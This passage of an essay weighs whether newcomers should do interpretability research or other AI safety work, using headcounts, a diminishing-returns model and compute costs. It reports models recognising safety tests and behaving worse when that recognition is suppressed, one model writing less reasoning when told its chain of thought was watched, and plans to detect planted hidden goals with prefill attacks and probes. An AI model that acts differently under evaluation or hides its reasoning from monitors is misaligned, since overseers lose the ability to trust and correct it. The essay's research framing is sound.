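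But in the same example, the other fields have 600 people and need 8,500. Interpretability has about 27% of the people it needs, while the other fields together have about 7%. A newcomer motivated by the shortage should, other things equal, go where it is worse. The shortage is a reason to think she would add more value in interpretability than outside safety, but not a reason to think she would add more there than in control.

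The shortage is a reason to work on safety, but only for some people is it a reason to choose interpretability. A programmer who would otherwise stay in an ordinary software job should enter interpretability if it is the only part of safety she would stick with. The same goes for someone whom no team in another safety field can take on. For a funder, the shortage is a reason to spend more on safety overall, but it doesn't show how to divide the money.

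To choose interpretability over other safety fields, a newcomer needs to believe it offers something the others don't. Amodei thinks it does, because researchers who understand how a model works could in principle deduce what it would do in a situation they cannot stage. He compares this to opening a watch that is ticking normally and finding a worn part that will soon break. Behavioural tests cannot directly show what a model would do in such a situation, and they are even less reliable when the model recognises them as tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests. When Anthropic's interpretability team altered a test model's internals so that it no longer recognised that it was being evaluated, it behaved worse.

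This problem has since become more serious. 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-6 Astra recognised safety tests about half the time. When testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. Astra's behaviour weakens the case for reading chains of thought, which counts as interpretability under the broad definition, and strengthens the case for methods that read activations.

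In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems that try to expose the model's weaknesses. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expected such tests to start failing as the stakes rose. The results from Astra suggest that the tests have since begun to fail. That makes the investment more urgent, but it doesn't show that interpretability is ready to replace the tests. In the meantime, someone who can design tests that are harder for models to recognise may be just as useful as an interpretability researcher.

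The urgency is also a stronger reason for insiders to enter the field than for outsiders. A newcomer outside the labs would have to develop methods on open-weight models and rely on a lab or an embedded evaluator to apply them to a closed model such as Astra.

### Other claims on behalf of outsiders

Supporters of outside interpretability make four further claims:

- Open-weight models give outsiders enough to study. Supporters expect much of what outsiders learn from them to hold for the labs' own models too.
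- Many independent researchers will catch mistakes that a single team misses. They don't share an employer or its habits of thought, and they lose nothing if a lab's favourite method turns out to be flawed.
- Interpretability is easy to enter, so a beginner can find out early whether she is good at it. Strad argues that this makes outreach more effective, because someone who becomes interested can start without first joining a lab.
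- Outsiders can publish their results, and any company can then use them. A good paper also gives a newcomer something to show an employer, even if she later moves to another field.

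## The case for deciding by personal fit and kind of work

Advice to enter or avoid interpretability usually goes to all newcomers alike. People who hold the middle view think this is too general. Someone who would be outstanding in interpretability but ordinary in other fields needs different advice from someone who would be ordinary in any field. Interpretability also covers very different kinds of work, from a two-week experiment on why a chatbot misbehaved to a decade-long attempt to explain a network completely.

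### Are researchers interchangeable?

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that many people in AI safety focus too much on neglectedness. They assume that a researcher could do equally good work in a more neglected field, which he thinks is often false. He expects he would be much less effective outside interpretability, even ignoring what he has learned about it, because quick feedback motivates him and he finds the problems beautiful.

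He also thinks that the best junior researchers are far better than the good ones. In his words, "the tails are heavy and long". Book sales have a heavy tail, since most titles sell few copies and a handful sell millions. If research resembles book sales, a few people produce much of a field's value, so it matters a great deal whether they work where they excel.

Whether strong interpretability researchers would excel elsewhere depends on what makes them good. Nanda thinks that those who are driven, clever and flexible could probably succeed in most fields. Others are superb at experimental science, a skill he hears is also valuable in control but thinks is less useful in much of machine learning. Still others thrive on interpretability's quick feedback and could make themselves do ordinary machine learning, but with less energy.

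The evidence for all this is thin. Nanda admits he has no controlled trial. He has supervised about 50 people, but he chose them through a demanding application process and then watched them do interpretability, so he can't know how most of them would have done in control. His former trainee Cody Rushing did move to control, so at least some ability transfers. Most newcomers are also not in the heavy tail, and for them the argument is a weak reason to stay in a crowded field. The advantage they would need to justify staying depends on how much crowding lowers the value of one more researcher.

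### Can a 20-year-old know where she would excel?

Wiblin could see how someone might suit microeconomics and not macroeconomics, but he found it hard to imagine someone who suited mechanistic interpretability extremely well and not control, model organisms or scalable oversight. He granted that this might only reflect his distance from the field. He asked whether the people who come to Nanda at 19 or 20 differ much in what they suit.

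Nanda said that newcomers should try more than one area, and didn't claim that they could tell in advance which would suit them. He warned that it is easy to learn only about interpretability, conclude that it is amazing and never consider anything else. He also said that people apply for too few positions and are very bad at judging their own fit. He would be sad if someone who was slightly below the standard for control, but would have been solid in interpretability, tried only control and failed. He therefore wants newcomers to apply widely, even if they put most of their effort into the fields they think are neglected.

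If people judge their own fit badly, their results are a better guide than their enthusiasm. But results can mislead too, because interpretability has better tutorials than the newer safety fields. A beginner who spends two weeks on interpretability and two on AI control may well get further in interpretability even if she is better suited to control. She would learn more by asking an experienced researcher in each field how her attempt compares with other beginners' attempts there.

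### How Google DeepMind's team now chooses its work

When Wiblin recorded the interview in July 2025, Nanda said that the expected value of entering interpretability had not fallen much. He had become more pessimistic about risky attempts at full understanding and more optimistic about modest projects. In December his team set out the procedure it now follows, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*:

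1. Choose a goal that matters for safety. The team calls this a "North Star", and it should be a stepping stone towards making artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of work, turn out well.
2. Choose a task that measures progress towards the goal. Nobody can study future systems yet, so this "proxy task" uses today's models. A task is good enough if success at it would convince you that you had moved closer to the goal.
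3. Try simple methods such as prompting and probing first. Develop something more complicated only if they fail.
4. Limit the time for exploration. A project may start from curiosity instead of a task, but then set a period in advance, ideally about two weeks, and at the end look for a task that tests what you found. If you find none, extend the period at most once.

Nanda's team illustrates this with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that recognised some of its tests. The goal is to stop models from acting differently when people test them, and the task is to suppress that difference in Sonnet 4.5. Lindsey's team at Anthropic needed only one pair of prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, to find a direction to steer against. With this steering, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose from zero to about 8%. The direction might have contained concepts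 related to misbehaviour, which would have raised the rate artificially. Nanda's team doubts that this happened but says researchers have to check.

But Lindsey's team didn't reach its result by following the procedure. The researchers started by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not especially helpful before then. Nanda's team accepts that this works for Lindsey's group, which has excellent judgement and is among the first to look inside each new Anthropic model, where there is plenty to find by chance. Nanda's team doesn't expect many readers to be in that position. An outsider therefore probably needs the time limits more than a lab employee does.

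### Why the team changed course, and its call to academics

Nanda's team was disappointed with its earlier work. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which later performed worse than simpler methods on several practical tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he learned little in the first half of that year, when he was mainly trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately. Nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for an SAE to be useful. Complete reverse-engineering also faces problems such as self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when a researcher disables one part, so the researcher can't tell what the disabled part did.

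Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour that safety researchers had previously only predicted, and researchers had become better at planting such behaviour in models, so there was more to study. The team also wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and takes seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five years. It says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because research with feedback progresses faster.

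The team called on academics to work the same way. It concedes that it has frontier models, training data and computing power that outsiders lack, and says it chooses its projects accordingly. But it thinks starting with simple methods may help outsiders even more, because these methods need less computing power and engineering. It says academics who only want to understand networks may not need a safety goal, but should still test their explanations on objective tasks, such as predicting how a change to the prompt will change the model's behaviour.

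The team denies that it changed course to prove its usefulness to Google, and notes that researchers outside AI companies had already made similar arguments. It also admits it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. This weakens its recommendation, because where one more researcher should go depends on where others already work.

### Gao's defence of ambitious work

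Four days later, Leo Gao argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the ambitious programme was not dead. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion.

Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives the programmer a little information, and the picture she builds from them may be wrong. When she switches to a debugger, which lets her inspect the program as it runs, she discovers false assumptions she hadn't noticed making. He thinks understanding a model's mechanisms would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example, that the model is honest or that it is scheming.

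Gao also wants knowledge that will outlast current models. Someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works doesn't know when it will break again. A safety method that works for unknown reasons has the same weakness, and he says many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point.

Nanda's team says ambitious work lacks good feedback, but Gao thinks it has plenty. For example, to test an explanation of a feature, researchers can use it to predict when the feature should be active, replace the real activations with the predicted ones, and check whether the model still performs as well. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures, so researchers use looser measures and tighten them as the techniques improve.

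His main evidence of progress is a comparison with the 2022 circuit that explains why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John". That circuit uses more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, for a total of over 1,500 channels, and leaves out the other half of each layer. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To check such a circuit, the researchers replace each part of the model outside it with that part's average value over the training text and see whether the circuit still performs the task.

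However, they achieved this by training new models from scratch with very few connections, so the results aren't directly comparable. Gao accepts that the method can't scale to frontier models. He hopes it could produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a 2018 language model, and that studying this equivalent would show researchers how to interpret the next size up.

### What the two sides say to each other

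A commenter on Gao's post questions whether full understanding is possible even in principle. The commenter argues that no one can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The commenter also asks what still separates ambitious researchers from pragmatic ones if the ambitious ones settle for good but uncertain answers, but still wants most of this research to continue. Even small models are hard to interpret. In January 2026, *AlgZoo*, a post that links to Gao's, presented models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that had not yet been interpreted. Cammarata's later claim that most neurons in a modern model have one main job is more encouraging, but it is preliminary.

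Critics of the pragmatic approach think it aims too low. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that ambitious work might transform the whole problem, for instance by guaranteeing that an AI reports its beliefs honestly, and asks whether pragmatic work can do more than strengthen existing strategies. Commenting on the DeepMind team's post, Richard Ngo raised much the same objection he had made to Segerie, that researchers who must first explain how their work will help may never attempt the most important science. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most progress in the world comes from modest steps, and that enough of them could greatly reduce the risk even if no single step solves the problem.

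David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, responded to the call in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). He recalls that around 1600 Venetian glassmakers were making spectacles, which were extremely useful, when Galileo ground their glass into better lenses and pointed them at the sky for no practical reason. A reader objected that Galileo had long been wrestling with the great scientific questions of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the essay. So the example supports curiosity directed at an important question, which is close to what Nanda's team recommends, though Bau would not require a practical payoff. He thinks the most important research, which doesn't fit neatly into either camp, uses interpretability to teach people things that AI systems have learned and humans never knew. He says the field does too little of it.

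Another worry is that success on a task may not mean progress toward the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* endorses the pragmatic turn but warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a careless test but miss real deception. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways a method could do well on the task without achieving the goal.

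In May 2026 the blog post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* applied its criticism to natural language autoencoders, a method in which Anthropic trains a model to translate activations into ordinary text. Anthropic acknowledges that the text may describe things that aren't in the activations, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced which part of the text. The post concludes that the method gives no mechanistic understanding and may mislead people who rely on it for monitoring. This conclusion is too harsh, because researchers can use the method to generate hypotheses and check them by other means, but it is a fair warning against treating the text as an explanation.

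*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025) proposes a way to combine the two approaches. Researchers would train an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, but force the information through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. The assistant would have to understand the model thoroughly, while people would judge it by whether its answers were correct. The main attraction is that the assistant should improve with more data and computing power, so the proposal is less attractive to an outsider who has little of either.

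### Which kind suits an outsider?

Ambitious work appeals to someone outside the labs because much of it uses small models, and because labs are probably less likely to do her project anyway now that two of the big lab teams are turning to nearer-term work. She wouldn't be the only one doing it, since Gao at OpenAI and Cammarata at Goodfire have also worked on it. A bigger problem is that a beginner can spend a year on a network without learning whether her approach is bad or merely slow. A doctoral student with several years of funding and a good supervisor can take that risk more easily than someone in a three-month programme.

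A new researcher outside the labs is more likely to duplicate a lab's work if she does applied interpretability. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full time on pragmatic interpretability, and it lists three papers and posts, all led by researchers at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. She can't compete with them on unreleased models, but she can on open-weight ones, especially if she avoids findings that have just gone viral, since many other people will follow those up too.

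In a companion piece, Google DeepMind's team calls the interpretability of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, extremely neglected. Standard methods suit a single pass through the network, but a chain of thought takes thousands of passes with a random choice of word at each. One method that the team helped to develop measures how much a sentence in the chain matters. The researcher makes the model continue many times from just before the sentence and many times from just after it, and compares how often it reaches the right answer:

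importance = P(right answer | text up to and including the sentence) − P(right answer | text before the sentence)

If 40 of 100 continuations succeed without the sentence and 75 of 100 succeed with it, the sentence's estimated effect is 0.35. With samples of that size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.13, so the sentence probably matters, and the researcher can study it with other tools.

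Newcomers have already done work of this kind. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, whom Nanda's team supervised at MATS, compared a reasoning model with the same model before its reasoning training. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the model reconsiders. When the trainees had the earlier model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider, they recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. But lab researchers supervised them, so their success is weaker evidence of what someone could do alone.

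For a new researcher's first project, applied work on a neglected question is usually the better choice, because she will find out sooner whether the project works and whether she is good at this kind of research. Ambitious work makes more sense once she has evidence of unusual ability and enough time to use it.

### Two plans for studying hidden goals

Suppose a newcomer has six months and wants to find out whether a model has a goal that it hides from its users.

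Under the pragmatic plan, her North Star is to detect hidden goals in powerful future systems. For her task, a colleague trains ten copies of an open-weight model and gives eight of them a secret goal, without telling her which. She has to pick them out and name the goals. She starts by questioning the models. Then she forces an answer to begin with "My secret plan is" and lets the model continue, which is called a prefill attack. She tries probes, steering and SAEs only after that, and she counts how many goals each method finds that questioning missed. After two weeks she should know whether the simple methods are enough.

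She can also improve on earlier experiments. Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar contest in which contestants had access to a dataset containing some of the suspicious training documents. Nanda's team points out that some solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate document search, so she should do without the training data. A commenter on the team's post expects smarter models to resist prefill attacks and suggests teaching a model about them in advance. She could do this with one of the ten models and test whether methods that read activations still work.

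Under the ambitious plan, she studies how a network represents and pursues a goal. She trains a small, sparsely connected network to solve mazes in which a signal at the start determines which of two targets it should seek. She looks for the circuit that carries the goal from the signal to the moves, then checks that she has found all of it by replacing everything outside it with average values. Six months might be enough to find one such circuit. Nanda's team would consider the network so artificial that she would need a convincing argument that the result applies to a frontier model. If it did apply, it might help researchers find goals that nobody had planted.

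She can adopt the team's discipline and still pursue the ambitious question. She can use the circuit to predict which target the network will seek before she runs it on a maze unlike any in its training. If the circuit also suggests where a language model might represent its goals, she can test that idea on her colleague's ten models. If the idea fails there, she could avoid spending another year on mazes.

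## How crowded interpretability is

People who advise newcomers to leave interpretability assume that other safety fields are less crowded. Nobody keeps a register of safety researchers, so the evidence comes from volunteers' counts, workshop figures and company announcements. These suggest that between 120 and a few hundred people work on interpretability, which makes it one of the largest fields in technical AI safety, though not the largest.

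### Counting by organisation

The most detailed public count of AI safety staff dates from September 2025. Its author searched for safety organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many full-time-equivalent staff each one had. The totals were about 600 in technical safety research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so non-technical work seems to have grown faster.

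The count puts each technical organisation in a single category. The interpretability entries add up to 122 FTEs at ten organisations, about a fifth of the technical total. Anthropic had 40 of them. The other 82 were outside the frontier labs, including 29 at Goodfire, 15 at Transluce (which builds open tools for explaining AI models), and 12 in David Bau's group at Northeastern. Nearly half of the FTEs, 57 of the 122, were at six organisations that began in 2024 and were less than two years old at the time.

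Assigning each organisation a single category distorts the total of 122 in both directions. All 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers count as interpretability staff, although the company also does other safety research. Google DeepMind's 30 count as miscellaneous and OpenAI's 15 as language-model safety, so the total leaves out Nanda's and Leo Gao's interpretability teams.

Several readers thought the count was too low. One was surprised by how few people it listed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another believed that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had passed 40. The author replied that the lab figures came from published research agendas and papers, and might be too low because both companies were growing quickly. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. He added that the count left out many Chinese groups, as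 well as academics who work on safety but don't belong to an organisation that uses the term.

Another reader noticed that the author's revisions had consistently raised the figures for past years, and reasoned that the true number could be 50–100% higher if the latest figures need similar corrections. Applying the same percentage increase to interpretability gives roughly 180 to 240 FTEs.

The growth rates are less reliable than the headcounts. The author fitted a curve showing technical safety staff growing by 21% a year, but assumed that each organisation had always had its present number of staff, which would mean Google DeepMind had 30 safety researchers in 2010. This assumption overstates the early headcounts and therefore understates growth. The author's separate estimates of 300 people in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply growth of about 26% a year, although the two estimates used different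 methods. Neither rate is specific to interpretability.

### Counting by topic

An annual review of technical safety research estimates the number of FTEs working on each topic. Its compilers used only public information, spent about two hours on each topic and don't claim to be specialists in most of them. The table gives their estimates for selected topics, with the number of papers and posts they listed for the year to November 2025.

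| Topic | What researchers do | FTEs | Papers and posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | | | |
| Reverse engineering | Find and test a model's circuits | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding | Split activations into features, mainly with SAEs | 50–100 | 44 |
| Monitoring concepts | Find directions for concepts and use them to audit models | 50–100 | 11 |
| Activation engineering | Steer models by changing their activations | 20–100 | 15 |
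| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply simple methods to concrete safety problems | 30–60 | 3 |
| Lie and deception detectors | Detect when a model is lying | 10–50 | 11 |
| Model diffing | Compare a model before and after further training | 10–30 | 9 |
| **Other fields** | | | |
| Capability evaluations | Test what models are able to do | 100+ | 34 |
| Safeguards | Block jailbreaks and harmful outputs in use | 100+ | 6 |
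| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct | 10–100 | 17 |
| Scheming evaluations | Test whether models secretly pursue their own goals | 30–60 | 7 |
| Emergent misalignment | Study how narrow bad training makes a model bad in general | 10–50 | 17 |
| AI control | Use models safely even if they are hostile | 5–50 | 22 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Supervise strong models with weaker ones | 2–20 | 4 |

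The review lists 14 interpretability topics, and their ranges add up to about 380–930 FTEs. That total counts many people more than once; Nanda, for instance, appears under three topics. If the average researcher also appears under three, the real range is about 130–310 FTEs, which fits the corrected count by organisation.

The ranges are very rough, and the review contains mistakes. Someone from AE Studio, one of the organisations it covers, pointed out that three of the papers and posts listed for the company had titles that didn't exist. The broad pattern is still informative. The largest group in technical safety works on iterative alignment, the review's term for adjusting models during training until they behave better. The compilers estimate that this group has more than 500 people "in some sense", mostly in the labs' own training teams.

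A newcomer who leaves interpretability for evaluations would be entering another crowded field. The review lists about 180 papers and posts on evaluations, against about 200 on interpretability, and the count by organisation includes 100 FTEs at just three evaluation groups: METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute.

AI control looks much smaller than interpretability. The estimate for control ranges from five to 50 people, but five people could hardly have produced 22 papers and posts in a year, so 50 is more believable. Interpretability would then have roughly three to six times as many people as control. The gap is larger in the count by organisation, which includes only 11 FTEs in control, but that count leaves out people who work on control inside the labs and the AI Security Institute.

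The differences within interpretability are almost as large. Perhaps 100–200 people work on reverse engineering, while 10–30 work on model diffing, which may be a smaller field than control. A researcher who picks model diffing could therefore have less competition than one who leaves interpretability for control.

### More papers in 2026

The clearest figures for 2026 are for paper submissions. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026), written by the workshop's programme chairs, reports 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The last increase took only seven months. The 2025 workshop drew more than 600 attendees, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the 2026 event.

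Submissions rose more than fivefold in two years, but the number of researchers probably rose much less. Single-author papers rose from about 13 in 2024 (9% of submissions) to about 200 in 2026 (24%), which accounts for more than a quarter of the total growth. People who submitted several papers as first author accounted for about 6% of submissions in 2024 and 19% in 2026, and one of them was first author on six.

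AI tools have probably contributed to the growth in submissions. Arditi and colleagues divided each paper into chunks and ran them through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Papers by single authors and by repeat first authors contained more AI-written text than average. The workshop's spotlight papers contained much less, and over 90% of them had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged. Rejected papers had the most flagged text. Competition to do excellent work has therefore probably grown more slowly than the number of submissions.

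Pangram scores only the style of the writing, so its scores don't show whether a person or an AI system did the research. Someone with sound results who used AI to improve her English might get a high score. But the chairs, specialists in the subject, often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. They rejected 59 submissions before review for incomprehensible abstracts or invented references. Papers like these add little to knowledge and take up reviewers' time, so one more can leave the field slightly worse off.

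Submissions to major AI conferences have also grown roughly exponentially, so part of the workshop's growth reflects the expansion of AI research as a whole and doesn't show that interpretability is taking a larger share of safety researchers.

### What labs and investors are paying for

Anthropic does not publish the size of its interpretability team. In a job advertisement, it calls interpretability one of its "core research bets on AI safety" and says it is hiring more engineers and scientists for the team. Its research pages list 35 posts from the interpretability team, 50 from the alignment team and 38 from the team that stress-tests its models. By this measure, interpretability is one of several large programmes at the company, though a post can range from a short note to a year's work.

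Investors have put far more money into interpretability since early 2025. Goodfire raised $50 million from Anthropic and others less than a year after its founding, according to the company's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Amodei explained Anthropic's decision to invest in Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research*, calling mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

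Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). If a researcher cost $1 million a year including computing power, which is an invented figure, the new money would pay for 150 person-years of work. That is more than the whole field did in a year, according to the count by organisation.

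Only some of this money will go to research that reduces catastrophic risks. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a platform that customers use to inspect, train and monitor models. The company says it has halved a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and found new markers of Alzheimer's disease by inspecting a model trained on biological data. Goodfire also funds basic research and wants to make AI models safe. A newcomer building general tools for inspecting models would compete directly with Goodfire, while one testing whether a lab's lie detector works has much less reason to worry about the company.

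### How crowding changes the value of one more person

How much these headcounts matter depends on how quickly a field's returns diminish. In *Part 4* of a series on setting research priorities, Cotton-Barratt (2015) predicts that a field's output grows with the logarithm of the resources people put into it.

Cotton-Barratt's argument begins with a single problem that could take ten, 100 or 1,000 years of work, where each tenfold range seems equally likely. Going from ten years of work to 100 then adds as much to the chance of success as going from 100 to 1,000, although the second step takes ten times as much work. He extends this to a field that contains many different problems. He finds support in data on drug approvals, the history of research and other areas, but not AI safety.

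If a field has *n* researchers, the model gives its output as

*V*(*n*) = *k* ln *n*

where *k* stands for the field's importance. One more person adds *k* ln((*n* + 1)/*n*), which is very close to *k*/*n* unless the field is tiny. Doubling the number of people in a field therefore halves the value of the next one.

Lab staff should count towards *n* only to the extent that they do the same work as outsiders. If *s* measures this overlap, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap, then

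*n* = outsiders + *s* × lab staff

Suppose, for illustration, that a field has 100 outsiders and 100 lab staff. If the lab staff do exactly the same work as the outsiders, *s* is 1, *n* is 200 and a newcomer adds *k*/200. If only a fifth of the lab staff's work overlaps with the outsiders' work, *s* is 0.2, *n* is 120 and a newcomer adds *k*/120, which is two-thirds more.

Nobody has measured *s*, and it varies from project to project. It is probably close to 1 for someone who trains slightly better SAEs and close to 0 for someone who checks a lab's published claims.

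### How much better must she fit?

Personal fit can make up for crowding. If *f* measures how productive someone would be in a field, where 1 is an average newcomer, she adds about *f* × *k*/*n*. She should choose interpretability over another field when

*f* in interpretability ÷ *f* in the other field > (*n* in interpretability ÷ *n* in the other field) × (*k* in the other field ÷ *k* in interpretability)

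Suppose interpretability has an effective size of 200 and another field has 40, so interpretability is five times as crowded. If the two are equally important, a new researcher would have to be five times as productive in interpretability as in the other field to justify choosing it. Few beginners could be confident of that, even if Nanda is right that the best researchers are far better than the good ones.

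The requirement is lower under other assumptions. If lab staff's work overlaps with outsiders' by only a fifth, the effective size of interpretability drops from 200 to 120, and she needs to be three times as productive in interpretability as in the other field. If interpretability is also twice as important, 1.5 times is enough, and plenty of people might have that advantage.

How good a fit a newcomer needs to be also depends on how quickly returns diminish as a field grows. If output grows with the square root of headcount, a field five times as crowded requires a fit only √5, or about 2.2, times as good. If returns don't diminish at all, crowding is no reason to choose another field. The fivefold requirement is therefore an estimate from one plausible model.

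Comparing the number of people in interpretability and AI control can also mislead, because interpretability covers many topics while control is a single strategy. If interpretability consisted of five equally important topics with the same number of people in each, one topic would have a fifth of the people and a fifth of the importance, so its *k*/*n* would be the same as the whole field's. Interpretability has five times as many people as control, but this is a reason to prefer control only if interpretability is less than five times as important.

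### Where the model breaks down

The logarithmic model suits problems of unknown difficulty, but some research is more predictable. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away a huge pile of rubbish, where each extra payment gets about as much removed as the last. Some interpretability work may be like this. If 20 open-weight models each need the same safety check, the twentieth check may be nearly as useful as the first, so extra people remain valuable until every model has been checked.

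Other projects achieve nothing until enough people join. The Global Priorities Project considers a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another known to take 1,000 units of work, so the first 999 units can't finish it. Similarly, developing and distributing a COVID vaccine needed billions of dollars, so a second million would have made hardly any difference.

A new research field may need shared software, agreed tests and a few colleagues who can find each other's mistakes before anyone makes much progress. During this stage, each new person may add more than the last. The formula *k*/*n*, however, assigns the most value to the first few people, so it can exaggerate the value of joining a very small field, especially for a beginner who would have to build all the tools herself. The same field might be an excellent choice for an experienced engineer who can build tools that others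 will use.

Current headcounts also leave out past work. Cotton-Barratt's curve depends on all the resources that have ever gone into a field. Interpretability is older than control, so its easier discoveries are more likely to have been made already, and comparing current staff probably understates how far its returns have diminished. New methods can reverse this by opening up problems that nobody could study before, as Amodei thought recent work on circuits had done.

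The number of researchers will become a less useful measure of crowding as AI systems take over more of the research. Arditi and colleagues say that coding agents can already do much of the technical work on a doctoral-level project if a person directs them well. If one researcher can run five times as many experiments, a field can become more crowded without adding people. Competition will probably increase most for experiments that are easy to specify, such as applying a standard method to one more model, which beginners tend to choose.

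Finally, *k*/*n* overstates what a newcomer adds when a field is short of experienced supervisors rather than ideas. If she takes a training place that another good applicant would have filled, the field gains only the difference between her work and that person's.

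## What can be done without a lab's compute and models

Amodei thinks outsiders can do much interpretability research without huge computing resources, and he is largely right, because many experiments only require running one copy of one model for a few days. Outsiders are limited more by the size of the strongest open-weight models and the secrecy of closed ones.

### Hardware and what it costs

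To read a model's activations, a researcher has to load its parameters into the memory of one or more GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. She can work out in advance how much memory that takes:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 9 billion parameters takes 18 GB of memory at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes about 1 TB even at 8 bits (1 byte) per parameter, more than 50 times as much. Activations take some additional memory.

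Rental prices differ between providers and change often, so the table uses assumed round figures of $3 an hour for a GPU with 80 GB of memory and $4 an hour for one with 141 GB.

| What she needs | What fits | Example project | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free online notebook, typically with a 16 GB GPU | 4 billion parameters at 16 bits (8 GB) | Train a probe that detects harmful requests | Nothing |
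| One rented 80 GB GPU | 27 billion parameters at 16 bits (54 GB) | Find a refusal direction and steer with it | $120 for 40 hours |
| A rented server with eight 141 GB GPUs | 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits (1 TB) | Patch activations in a large reasoning model | $1,280 for 40 hours |
| A lab's private model and training data | Whatever the lab has built | Find out which training data taught a new model to recognise tests | Not for sale |

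For projects on a single GPU, her living costs will usually exceed the rent.

Training a model takes far more memory than running one. A standard training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter instead of two, because the GPU also stores the latest adjustment to each parameter and a running record of earlier ones. Retraining all of a 9-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 144 GB, more than one 80 GB GPU can hold. Researchers often reduce the memory needed by freezing the model and training a small add-on.

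A simple method, such as measuring how much each sentence in a chain of thought matters, can also become expensive with reasoning models. Suppose a chain has 200 sentences and 10,000 tokens, and she generates 100 continuations from each sentence, averaging 5,000 tokens each. She would need 100 million tokens for one maths problem. If her GPU writes 5,000 tokens a second, the job takes about five and a half hours and costs about $17. A study of 100 problems would cost about $1,700, so she might sample fewer sentences.

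### Why one set of sparse autoencoders filled 20 petabytes

Some projects are far beyond an individual's budget. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe how Google DeepMind trained SAEs for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. The team ran a large amount of text through each model, saved the activations to disk and trained the SAEs on them. The storage follows from a simple formula:

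storage = tokens × numbers per token × bytes per number

At each layer, Gemma 2 9B represents a token with 3,584 numbers, and the team saved each number at 32 bits (4 bytes). A billion tokens from one place in one layer take about 14 TB, and the team used 8 billion tokens for most of its SAEs, or about 115 TB. It saved activations at three places in each of the model's 42 layers: the attention output, the MLP output and the layer's final output. Those 126 places take about 14.5 petabytes, and the smaller Gemma 2 2B brings the total to about 19. The team saved about 20 petabytes in all, in the binary units that the paper uses, and the rest comes from longer runs, a few layers of a 27-billion-parameter model and some spare data.

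The team stored the activations instead of recomputing them each time, because it calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once.

Wiblin equated the computing power with that used to train GPT-3, but the paper's own figure is just over 20% of that. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. An SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B has about 940 million parameters, so training it on 8 billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. At the speed Lieberum and colleagues report, this would take about a day on eight of Google's older AI chips. They released more than 2,000 SAEs, many smaller than this one and a few much larger. If the average took 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, the total would be 6 × 10²², about a fifth of the 3 × 10²³ or so that GPT-3 is thought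 to have needed.

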